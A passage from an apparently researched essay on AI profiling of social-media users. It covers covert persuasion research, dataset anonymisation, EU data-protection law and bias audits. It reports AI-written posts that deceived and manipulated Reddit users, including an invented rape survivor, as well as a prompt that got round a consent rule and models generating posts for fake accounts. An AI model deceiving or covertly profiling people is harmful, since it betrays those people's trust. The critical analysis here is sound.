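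People who sign up for a study may be warier than people on a public forum, so this experiment couldn't have answered the Zurich team's exact question. But it does show that researchers can study covert persuasion on people who have consented to some of it. A private forum with recruited members would have been closer to the conditions on Reddit.

Kevin Munger, who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, offers a different test in *do not worry about ethical implications*. He thinks an experiment is ethical if what researchers do to people is ethical in itself, and that collecting the data raises the same concerns as it would in an observational study. By that standard, consent matters less than whether it is acceptable to invent a rape survivor to win an argument. Profiling also counts as something done to people, because the researchers used the profiles to decide what to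 write to them.

### What BluePrint hides and what it leaves visible

The moderators accepted some research without individual consent. One of them told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that the forum is happy to give data to researchers who ask first. The moderators would let researchers observe members but not manipulate them. BluePrint's creators only observed users, although they did not ask a community first.

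The BluePrint dataset contains 6.8 million actions by 236,331 Bluesky users, collected in March 2025 to study political discussion before Canada's federal election. About half of the actions are follows. Another 69,069 are unfollows and 805 are blocks, which people may not think of as public statements. The creators acknowledge that users "did not explicitly consent to research use" and try to compensate with several safeguards.

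The main one is pooling users into clusters of at least ten people. The researchers turned each post, quote and repost into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the lists for each user. An algorithm grouped users with similar averages. The dataset comes in versions with 2, 25, 100 and 1,000 clusters, and a model trained on a cluster learns to act like a typical member.

This makes it harder to build a model of Joan in particular, but a cluster can still reveal what its members have in common. If Joan is in a cluster of 200 people who nearly all campaign for the same party, anyone who learns her cluster can make a good guess at her politics, though the guess will be wrong if she is an exception.

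The researchers also removed identifying details. They used software to replace email addresses, phone numbers, web links and similar items with labels, and they replaced usernames mentioned in posts with a placeholder. But Joan's posts can still identify her, for example if she writes that she is the only night nurse on a named ward.

A bigger problem is that the rest of the wording stays the same, so someone might find the original post with a search engine. Rewording a post doesn't always prevent this. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tested 22 research reports that quoted Reddit users. He found the sources of all three reports with verbatim quotes and 11 of the 19 with reworded ones.

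Exact posting times could also identify people, so the researchers replaced them with positions in a sequence. This prevents anyone from matching a post to a Bluesky record by its exact time, but the text can still indicate when it was written, for example by mentioning last night's debate.

BluePrint protects users by giving them a different code name in each conversation. The researchers combined each account's identifier with the conversation's content and a secret key, then ran the result through a hash function, which produces a code that outsiders can't reverse. Someone who identifies a user in one conversation therefore can't use the code to find that user's other conversations in the dataset. But if they identified the user by searching for the text of a post, they have also found the user's public Bluesky account, where all the posts are under the same name. They may also learn the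 user's cluster, which the account doesn't show, because each conversation is labeled with the cluster of the user who acted last.

Users can fill in a form to have their data deleted from BluePrint, even if their posts are still on Bluesky. Joan can't use the form unless she knows the dataset exists, and nobody has told her. Deletion also doesn't affect copies other people have already downloaded, or models they have trained on those copies.

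Finally, the creators release the data but not the models they trained, and users must accept a licence that restricts the data to research. Withholding the models means outsiders do not get a ready-made imitation of each cluster. But anyone with the data can train one, and the licence will do little to stop people who are willing to break it.

### What pooling costs

*BluePrint* reports results for 5 of the 25 clusters. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a small open model, in two ways and compared it with its original version and two OpenAI models. The table gives averages over the five clusters. Shared vocabulary measures the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the 100 most characteristic terms in real and generated posts. The F1 score measures how well a model predicts users' actions, such as liking, following or ignoring.

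| Model | Shared vocabulary | F1 score for actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.013 | 0.335 |
| o3-mini | 0.021 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5 before fine-tuning | 0.010 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5, first fine-tuned version | 0.122 | 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5, second fine-tuned version | 0.131 | 0.355 |

Fine-tuning raised the overlap from about 2 terms in 100 to more than 20, but hardly improved predictions of people's actions. Results also varied a lot between clusters. The second fine-tuned version scored 0.62 for actions in the best cluster and 0.13 in the worst, where the original model had scored 0.19.

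The creators did not train models on single users for comparison, so it is unknown how much pooling users into clusters contributed to the poor predictions. Pooling could cause errors because, in a cluster where half the members like every post about rents and the other half ignore them, a model of the typical member will often be wrong. For text, the effect may be small, since the fine-tuned Llama that Schwager and colleagues tested gained little from a user's own history.

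Pooling also doesn't stop people from using the models to invent users. BluePrint's creators showed participants a real post and a generated one. Participants picked out the real post 71.9% of the time when the other came from the best model without fine-tuning, but only 56.0% of the time when it came from the best fine-tuned model. Guessing would give 50%. A pooled model would imitate Joan poorly, but it could write posts for many fake accounts that sound like her neighbours.

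### Agreeing to be read

Researchers have a reasonable case for using public posts without asking the people who wrote them. Anyone can read the posts, and reading them changes nothing for the writer. US rules generally exempt studies that only reuse publicly available information from the usual consent requirements, but this exemption is different from a waiver of consent for an experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed considered their study exempt from ethics review because the comments were public and no human had written them.

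Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar. The article also describes a paper based on a Reddit forum about schizophrenia, which its authors retracted after complaints from people with lived experience, even though they had reported ethical approval.

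The opposing view is that people who post in public agree to be read, but not to be profiled. When Joan tells a running forum about her night shifts, she expects runners to read the post, not someone to combine it with 399 others and estimate her politics. That estimate is new information that she never published and may not know exists.

Drawing conclusions about 236,331 people, storing the results and offering them for download is different from the everyday judgements to which a defender of the research might compare it. A neighbour who reads Joan's posts and decides she must favour rent control has done nothing wrong, even if the neighbour is mistaken.

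The stronger reply is that consent is hard to get from hundreds of thousands of users, and a study of willing volunteers may misrepresent everyone else. This justifies some research on public posts, particularly when researchers publish totals and nothing happens to the people studied. It is a much weaker argument for keeping a prediction about a named person, and weaker still for acting on it, as the Zurich team did.

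Permission from a forum's moderators doesn't entirely solve the problem. Moderators know the community and can refuse a bad study, but most members never chose them, and their permission doesn't mean that Joan has consented.

### How people react to their own profiles

Researchers have started to ask people how much they care about being profiled, since their views may differ from those of ethicists. For *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson (2026) built a fake social network filled with AI-generated users and posts. Participants knew they were in a study but thought they were testing a new platform. They spent at least five minutes posting, liking and following. The researchers then told them that an LLM could infer personal traits from this activity and asked whether they wanted a report on themselves.

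Of the 262 participants, 218 agreed and 44 (about one in six) refused, even though they lost nothing by refusing and the researchers had promised not to share the predictions without permission. The refusal rate might be much higher for a less benign use, such as advertising.

GPT-4o's guesses matched participants' recorded gender 78% of the time and their age band 43% of the time. Its age guesses tended to be too young, which pleased some participants. People said they were surprised, impressed or intrigued by correct guesses, and some were "freaked out". Some said they had expected the incorrect guesses because they had entered false details.

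Afterwards, 56.7% said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online, but Yu and colleagues didn't check whether they did. Caution might not help much, because most participants already considered themselves very protective of their data. Ratings of the model's accuracy were very weakly correlated with how active people had been on the platform (0.093), so being slightly less active would probably have made little difference.

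In a smaller study, 18 regular ChatGPT users looked at 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. They were more often curious than distressed. They disliked inferences that misrepresented them or didn't fit how they expected the system to use their data. They were also much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps having the inferences than with the chatbot's own company having them. This suggests that asking people whether they mind being profiled is too vague, since the answer depends on who gets the profile and for what purpose. However, the study covered private chats rather than public posts, and 18 people can't represent all users.

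Both studies probably understate objections to being profiled, because their participants volunteered and saw their profiles privately. The Reddit users learned from an announcement that they had been profiled, after strangers had used the profiles to try to change their minds.

### What each practice protects

Opt-in donation gives people the most control. Participants choose whether to share their posts, and researchers can ask again before a new use, as Yu and colleagues did before generating reports. However, the sample may be less representative, since people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

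Donation protects the donor's data, but it doesn't protect other people the model is later used on. Kogan, for example, trained his model on data from people who had agreed to share it, then used the model to score their friends. Consent to train a model should therefore limit whom its owners may apply it to.

Notice protects people only if they get it in time to act on it. The Zurich team gave notice after the experiment, when users could no longer take back a reply or avoid being profiled. Giving notice earlier need not ruin a study. A Retraction Watch reader, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested asking the forum in advance whether it would accept this type of deception, without giving the details. The moderators have said they would have declined. Their refusal would have inconvenienced the researchers, but that doesn't justify failing to ask. The university's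 ethics committee now intends to coordinate with communities before such experiments.

Deletion helps people who discover they are in a dataset and want to leave. It would work better if researchers notified users, kept a list of who had downloaded the data and required those people to delete the same records. Even then, removing Joan's posts from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them. European law also gives people rights to object to the use of their data and to have it erased, which don't depend on a researcher's goodwill.

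Unlike notice or deletion, pooling users' data into clusters protects people who never hear about the research. It suits studies that need only realistic group behavior. It offers little protection against conclusions about a whole group, and smaller, more uniform clusters protect their members less. A minimum of ten members is low for political data. Researchers could also refuse to release any cluster whose members nearly all share the same sensitive trait.

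AI companies could also have their models refuse to infer a named private individual's politics or health. This would help protect Joan from a curious employer who types her name into a chatbot. It would not have stopped the Zurich team, which could give a model a pseudonymous user's posts without naming anyone. The team's prompt also shows how easily someone can get around a rule that allows profiling with consent. A model cannot check whether the person agreed, so the company would have to get confirmation from Joan herself.

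## European law on inferred opinions

European law restricts guesses about people's politics much more tightly than American law does, even when the guesses are based on public posts. The main law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

Suppose Joan's city is in the EU, and a firm reads the public posts of 200,000 residents. It estimates each person's percentage chance of supporting rent control, then sells the names and scores to campaigns, landlords and employers. Joan has never heard of the firm. It gives her a 72% chance, although she intends to vote against rent control.

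### Guesses as personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a dispute about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a script. The firm's 72% is an assessment of Joan, so it is personal data about her even though it is misleading.

Producing the score is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. The definition doesn't depend on whether the prediction is accurate or whether anyone acts on it. Profiling is generally legal, but it requires a legal basis and a stated purpose, and may use only the data needed for that purpose.

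The firm couldn't escape these rules by moving abroad, because they also apply to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. The GDPR's 24th recital (an explanatory passage) mentions profiling to predict "personal preferences, behaviours and attitudes". Replacing names with codes wouldn't necessarily help either. Data remain personal if someone could reasonably be expected to identify the person, and that depends partly on the cost and the available technology. Now that an AI agent can unmask some pseudonymous users for a few dollars, more accounts should count as identifiable.

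The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so someone who guesses a neighbour's politics out of curiosity is probably exempt. It also doesn't cover national security, and police investigating crimes follow a separate directive.

### Political opinions that nobody stated

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, including data "revealing" political opinions, unless an exception applies. Joan has never revealed her opinion of rent control, so the firm might argue that it holds no such data.

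The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait get the same protection as data which state it. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation from the name of their spouse or partner.

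The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions and trade-union membership, but the formal ruling mentions only sexual orientation. Political opinions are probably the easier case, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" them, and the judges noted that this word fits indirect deductions well. They had more difficulty with "concerning", the word Article 9 uses for sexual orientation, because it seemed to require a more direct link.

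A partner's name supports a fairly confident deduction, whereas a score based on complaints about heating may be hardly better than a guess. The Court has since dealt with weaker evidence. Case C-252/21 concerned Meta's linking of Facebook accounts to their owners' visits to other websites. Under the 2023 ruling, reproduced in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), this counts as processing special category data if it allows sensitive information to be revealed. The judges added in their reasoning that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

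The ban also covers wrong inferences. Otherwise a firm could defend itself by showing that its scores were inaccurate, and the people it had mislabelled would have the least protection.

Something very similar to the invented case happened in Austria. From 2017 the Austrian postal company, which also sells addresses for advertising, used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people favoured. One man was offended to learn that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a particular party, and he claimed €1,000 in compensation. Austrian courts treated the estimates as data about political opinions. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle someone to compensation. The claimant must have suffered damage, though it needn't be serious.

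The limits of the ban are less clear. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* warns that, taken to its logical conclusion, the Court's approach would make almost any information sensitive, because someone could deduce something sensitive from it. If liking curly fries can help predict a trait, a list of Likes might be special category data before anyone has analysed it. Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General who advised the Court in the Meta case, suggested asking whether the data allow someone to categorise users by the sensitive trait. According to *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case Part 2*, the judgment neither endorses nor contradicts that test.

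The firm would lose either way, because its whole business is categorising people by political opinion. The uncertainty matters more to a platform that ranks posts using lists of numbers that may reflect members' politics, even though none is labelled as political.

### Consent and public posts

To sell its scores legally, the firm needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. Explicit consent would be enough, but the firm hasn't asked anyone for it. A political party may keep data on its own members and regular contacts, but that exception doesn't cover a data broker. The exceptions for research and for substantial public interest both require a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards. That leaves the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public".

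The Court reads this exception narrowly. In the Meta case, it held that visiting a website does not in itself make the visit public. Clicking a Like or Share button on such a site makes that data public only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, knowing the facts, to let an unlimited number of people see it. There is a stronger case for applying the exception to a post on an open account than to a click on another company's website. But Joan made public only that her heating had broken down, and the firm inferred her opinion on rent control.

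People who publicly disclose a sensitive fact keep legal protection for other data related to it. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who brought Case C-446/21, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. If Joan posted "I'm voting no on rent control", the firm might be allowed to record that statement, but by the same reasoning it couldn't treat the post as permission to analyse her likes and follows.

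The Court also held that Meta couldn't combine and analyse all its data about a person for advertising without limits on the age or type of data. The same objection applies to a firm that reads everything Joan has posted since she opened her account.

The firm still needs an ordinary legal basis to use opinions that people have made public. It would probably claim a legitimate interest in selling its scores. Under the 2023 Meta ruling, it would have to tell people what that interest is, use only the data strictly necessary for it, and show that their rights don't outweigh it.

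### Correcting a prediction

The GDPR's accuracy principle requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. People can also demand a correction, but it is unclear what correcting a probability would mean.

The firm could answer Joan that her 72% score is a probability, not a claim that she supports rent control. If its model is well calibrated, 28 of every 100 people with her score oppose rent control, and she happens to be one of them. The firm would give all 28 the same answer, so no score would ever count as wrong.

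*Nowak* gives this argument some support. The Court said that exam candidates can't use the right to correction to change their wrong answers, because the script accurately records what they knew on the day. The firm could likewise say that its file accurately records what the model predicted. But the Court also said that accuracy depends on the data's purpose. The firm sells the scores to tell buyers what particular people think, and for that purpose Joan's score is misleading. The Court doesn't appear to have decided how someone should correct a probability. Joan could at least ask the firm to add a statement from her to the file.

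To correct the prediction, Joan would have to tell a data broker how she really intends to vote, which would also give the firm a correctly labelled example for training its next model. Erasure is a better remedy because she only needs to show that the firm had no right to process the data, whatever her real opinion is.

| Right | What Joan can demand | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Notice that the firm has her data, usually within a month | The firm may say that notifying everyone is a disproportionate effort |
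| Access | A copy of the data and details of who received them | She has to know that the firm exists |
| Correction | A corrected score or an added statement | The firm may say that a probability can't be wrong |
| Erasure | Deletion of data processed unlawfully, and notice to the buyers | Buyers may already have acted on the score |
| Objection | An end to the profiling, with no exceptions if it is for direct marketing | For other purposes, the firm may claim compelling grounds to continue |
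| Human review | A person's involvement in certain automated decisions | Few uses of the score may count as such decisions |

The other rights depend largely on the right to information. In 2019 Poland's data-protection authority fined Bisnode, a company that had collected data on more than six million people from public registers. Bisnode had emailed about 90,000 of them and considered writing to the rest too expensive. More than 12,000 of those emailed, about 13%, objected, so many of the rest would presumably have objected too.

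### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A firm that predicts people's opinions might reply that it only supplies numbers and that its customers make the decisions.

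Schufa, a German credit agency, made this argument in case C-634/21, after a woman was refused a loan and wanted to know how it had scored her. The Court held in 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank was unable to explain the score and Schufa would not have been required to.

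Suppose a landlord rejects every applicant with a score above 60%, to avoid tenants who want rents capped. Under the Schufa ruling, the firm that produced the score has then made an automated decision about Joan. If that decision rests on special category data, Article 22 also requires the firm to have her explicit consent or a basis in a law serving a substantial public interest.

A campaign that uses the score to decide whether Joan gets a leaflet probably doesn't affect her significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. An employer who sees the score before interviewing her is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how much weight the employer gave the score, which Joan can't observe. Human review would also achieve little if the reviewer saw only the same score.

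### The AI Act and political advertising

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, and those bans have applied since February 2025. One ban covers systems that infer people's political opinions from biometric data such as faces or voices. It would prohibit a shop camera that guessed which party customers support, but it does not cover software that guesses this from their posts.

Another ban, on social scoring, could also affect the landlord. It applies when an AI system rates people over time by their behaviour or predicted characteristics, and the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Refusing Joan a flat because of her posts about heating and running might count, though much would depend on how courts interpret "unrelated".

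The AI Act also allows high-risk systems, subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. These systems include recruitment tools and tools meant to influence how people vote. The category excludes campaign tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign, and the firm would probably say that this exclusion covers a list for sorting leaflets. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Permission under the AI Act doesn't make the scores legal, because the GDPR still applies.

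The 2024 regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, is more useful against the firm. A campaign may use personal data to target political ads online only if the data came from the person and the person gave separate, explicit consent to political advertising. Profiling with special category data is forbidden even with consent. The campaign therefore couldn't use the firm's scores to choose who sees its online ads. The same rules would also have barred using Cambridge Analytica's scores for the friends of app users in this way.

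These targeting rules don't cover paper leaflets or canvassers, so a campaign with Joan's score could still send someone to her door, and only the GDPR would restrict this. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU before the regulation took effect, saying it was too difficult to comply with, and small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

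The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, had not changed the GDPR by early December 2026. A draft leaked shortly before publication would have limited the ban in Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, undoing most of the protection established in the Lithuanian case. The Commission dropped this limit from the published version.

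That version still contained large changes, including a narrower definition of personal data. The member states' first compromise removed the narrower definition and the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

The states were less consistent about AI. The Commission wanted to let companies rely on a legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or run AI systems. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the states opposed a clause allowing this. However, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October that includes a version of the clause.

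noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, says companies could now use personal data for AI with "virtually no restrictions". For political opinions this is an exaggeration, because a legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban in Article 9. A separate exception for special category data in AI is therefore more important to Joan. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council would allow such data in AI training with new safeguards. In the Commission's version, the exception was for sensitive data left in a system despite efforts to keep them out, and developers had to remove any they found or, if that was too much work, keep them out of the system's output. A firm that deliberately produces political scores could hardly rely on that.

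Critics still think the exception is too broad. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that it would cover operating AI systems as well as training them, and considers the existing rules sufficient. Latvia argued in comments published by the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

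The clause on legitimate interests could matter more for guesses outside Article 9, such as income or personality. A company that used an LLM to make them would find it easier to claim a legal basis than one that used a spreadsheet. But the Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that the Parliament's talks had been paused after a split in the largest party group.

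### Weak enforcement or a gap in the law

The invented firm breaks the law repeatedly. It processes political opinions without a legal exception that allows it, and probably doesn't tell the 200,000 people whose data it has. People who think the GDPR is adequate can cite cases like this to argue that Europe needs action from regulators rather than another right. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) similarly argues that reforming the text without reforming enforcement will achieve less than it should.

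Some European data-protection fines have been annulled or gone largely unpaid. Austria's data-protection authority fined the postal company €18 million in 2019, but a court annulled the fine a year later on procedural grounds, and the litigation continued. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photos it found online, but the company has disputed their jurisdiction and largely avoided paying. Enforcement is sometimes costly for companies, however. In October 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org, on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported a record fine for a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr.

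Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that better enforcement wouldn't be enough, because people have the least control over inferences, even though others often act on them. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before making a risky inference, a company would have to show why the data were an acceptable basis for it, why it needed the inference and how reliable the method was. People could then challenge the result.

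For political opinions, the existing ban in Article 9 of the GDPR is already stricter than Wachter and Mittelstadt's test, since a firm with a good reason and a very accurate model might pass the test and still break Article 9. Their argument is much more convincing for traits that Article 9 doesn't list. The GDPR sets no minimum accuracy for a conscientiousness score, for example, so a company can sell one that correlates with people's own answers at 0.22 as long as it meets the general rules.

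Individual rights would not have revealed the bias at the hospital that shortlisted applicants by conscientiousness. Mark, who was left off the list because the LLM scored men lower, could ask for his score and perhaps dispute it. But the right of access covers only his own data, so he couldn't use it to learn that Joan had the same questionnaire result and a higher score. To discover the bias, someone would have to compare the scores of many men and women.

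## Auditing for bias before and after release

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tested how X's feed treated different kinds of users in November 2024. X had changed the system before the results were published in July 2026. *Polarization by Default* reports that by November 2025 the LLM Grok was ranking posts in both X's main feed and the "Following" feed, which the audit had used as an unranked comparison.

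A bias audit can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Teenagers invent slang and their parents pick it up. People leave a platform, and those who stay may be older or more political than the users the company tested its model on. Companies also replace their models. Peters and Matz found age differences in GPT-3.5's errors that they did not find in GPT-4's, so a company that switched between the two could have changed its system's bias without meaning to.

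### A continuous audit, step by step

Suppose a platform uses a model to predict from posts which users are under 18, and restricts those users' accounts until they prove their age. Joan, the invented nurse, is in her thirties, but if the model labels her a teenager, she loses access to a group for night-shift workers. A continuous audit of this system could have seven steps.

1. Name the decision and the groups. The decision here is to restrict an account, so the audit should measure who gets restricted, and not just how well the model guesses ages. The groups might include men and women, age bands, ethnic groups and combinations of these. The company should choose them before it sees any results, or it can pick the comparisons that flatter it.
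2. Recruit a panel of users who agree to the test and report their own traits. For this system it would need adults and, with their parents' permission, teenagers. It should include people who post very little.
3. Measure accuracy, false positives (adults labelled as teenagers), missed teenagers and calibration for each group. A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.
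4. Set limits that trigger action. The company might investigate if the system wrongly restricts more than 7% of the adults in any group, and stop automatic restrictions at 10%.
5. Repeat the test on a schedule, and before every change of model or prompt. Some panel members should be new each time, in case developers have tuned the model to the old ones.
6. Publish the results, with the model version, the dates, the number of people in each group and the number whose traits are unknown.
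7. Give affected people a remedy. Joan needs to know why she lost access and how to get it back quickly, preferably without uploading her passport. If many people in her position appeal successfully, the company should look for others who didn't appeal.

Calibration needs checking by group because a model's confidence can be accurate on average but wrong for every group. Suppose a model is 70% confident that each of 100 users is a teenager, and 70 of them are. If 80 of the users write standard English and 60 of those are teenagers, the model is correct for 75% of that group. The other 20 users write in a dialect, and only 10 of them are teenagers, so the model is correct for 50%.

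A company can't always equalise every measure across groups. For example, a model might screen two groups of 1,000 users, with 200 teenagers in one and 100 in the other. In both groups it finds 80% of the teenagers, and 80% of the people it flags are teenagers. It therefore flags 200 people in the first group, including 40 of the 800 adults (5%), and 100 in the second, including 20 of the 900 adults (2.2%). Making the 5% and 2.2% rates equal would mean changing one of the 80% figures in at least one group. The company therefore has to decide early which error matters most.

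An audit should also publish each group's results, not only the gap between them, because a company can close a gap by making the system worse for everyone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found this when testing ways to reduce bias in models built on US census data. One method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise their error rates, reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served group.

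Tomar also measured how much an audit's conclusions vary by chance. Rerunning a complete audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, changed the recommended method in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some people's race and sex from the methods changed it in only 37.3%. An auditor who reported only the second figure would have attributed those changes to the missing data, though they may have been random variation.

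### How an average can hide a doubling

The platform's panel has 800 teenagers and 3,200 adults, and 400 of the adults write in a dialect. At the first audit, the system wrongly restricts 5% of the adults who write in the dialect and 5% of the other adults. Over the next year, teenagers elsewhere start using words from the dialect, as American teenagers often do with African American English. The company retrains its model on recent posts, and the model now treats those words as a sign of youth.

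| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect-speaking adults wrongly restricted (of 400) | 20 (5%) | 40 (10%) |
| Other adults wrongly restricted (of 2,800) | 140 (5%) | 126 (4.5%) |
| Teenagers missed (of 800) | 120 (15%) | 114 (14.3%) |
| All errors (of 4,000) | 280 | 280 |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 93% |

The false-positive rate for dialect speakers has doubled, but small improvements elsewhere offset the increase. Even the false-positive rate for all adults has risen only from 5.0% to 5.2%.

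To notice the change, the company needs enough dialect speakers on the panel. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, and each audit uses different people, the number of adults it needs from the group in each audit is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The panel's 400 dialect speakers are just short of the number needed. With 100, the chance of detecting a doubling would be about one in four. Rarer errors require far more people, about 2,300 per audit to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

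Auditing combinations of groups is expensive. Two genders, four age bands and five ethnic groups give 40 combinations, which would need about 17,200 adults. A random sample would also contain too few people from small groups, so the company would have to recruit extra members from them. If it tests 40 groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it will get two false alarms per audit on average, so it should confirm any worrying result on new people. It needs a smaller panel to compare two versions of a model, because it can run both on the same posts and see which people's labels change.

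### Audits of feeds and messages

Outsiders can run some audits without a company's help. Morosini and colleagues created 1,120 accounts on X, based on 14 invented personas with different demographics and politics. They used GPT-4o to process each post in character and select whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Unlike the Zurich team's accounts on Reddit, these accounts never posted.

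Each persona had 80 accounts with identical instructions. Twenty kept the persona's own profile, and three other sets of 20 each changed one thing that X could see or guess: age, gender or location. Because the instructions stayed the same, any systematic difference between the feeds came from X's response to the profile. An audit of real users can't easily separate that response from the effects of users' own behavior, since men and women, for example, may behave differently.

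Averaged over all personas, the profile changes had little effect. Two of 18 comparisons were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gender made no detectable difference, though X may not have inferred it, because the display name was the only clue. But when the researchers looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. With only 20 accounts in each set, the individual effects are unreliable, but together they suggest that X did respond to demographics and that the effects cancelled out in the average.

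The differences by political leaning were much clearer. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were about 39% more common in the ranked feed. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts were more common in the ranked feed for both groups. All the accounts were new and the test took place around a presidential election, so long-standing users in a quieter month may see different feeds.

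*Polarization by Default* describes a test of the kind of system that has replaced X's old one, though the test did not include Grok. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly picked ten posts out of 100, using six different prompts and posts from three platforms. Models from all three companies favoured polarising posts. On posts from X, they also picked left-leaning authors more often than those authors' share of the posts would predict. This political bias was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation, but changing the prompt did little to remove it.

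The models saw only the text of each post, with no name or profile, so the bias must have come from what people wrote about and how they wrote it. Hiding users' identities would not have helped. To detect the bias, the researchers needed to know users' politics, so they had two small LLMs infer this from profiles and posts. The politics of 37% of users remained unknown, and some of the other labels are presumably wrong.

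Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, examined what happens after a system has a demographic label. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote short messages for or against fossil fuels, addressed to men or women in four age bands. Islam scored each message's forcefulness by adding three numbers:

score = (H − L)/(H + L) + (C − U)/(C + U) + 0.1 × I

H and L are the numbers of verbs that suggest high and low agency, C and U are the numbers of certainty words ("must") and hedges ("might"), and I is the number of direct instructions. A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, two certainty words, one hedge, and two instructions would score 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.2 = 1.03.

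Messages for men scored higher than messages for women, which tended to be warmer and more hedged. The gaps grew when the prompt also specified a theme and a region, as a real campaign's prompt would. An audit whose prompts omit these details may therefore underestimate the bias in a finished product. The score counts words and doesn't measure whether anyone was persuaded, so it can't show which group the models would influence more.

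### Testing for traits that nobody should infer

To find out whether its system restricts more adults from one ethnic group, the platform needs to know some users' ethnicity. It could guess from their posts, but that would be the kind of inference the audit is supposed to control, and wrong guesses would make the result less accurate. If only half the people it classed as dialect speakers spoke the dialect, and the rest had the same false-positive rate as other adults, the platform would measure dialect speakers' false-positive rate at the second audit as 7.25% instead of 10%.

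A consenting panel largely avoids this, because the platform needs sensitive data from only a few thousand volunteers. But members of a group that distrusts the platform may be the least likely to join.

Another possibility is to reduce bias without demographic labels. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, worked with models that predict whether an answer on a Stack Exchange question-and-answer site is helpful. Such a model turns the answer into a list of numbers, x. The researchers found the patterns in those numbers that varied most closely with the "About me" texts of the people who wrote the answers, then removed them:

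x′ = x − UUᵀx

The columns of U are the patterns to remove. Removing them narrowed the gaps between groups in many of the tests, sometimes by more than methods that used demographic labels did, although predictions could become less accurate. The method depends on what people put in their profiles, so it may not remove a bias connected with something they leave out.

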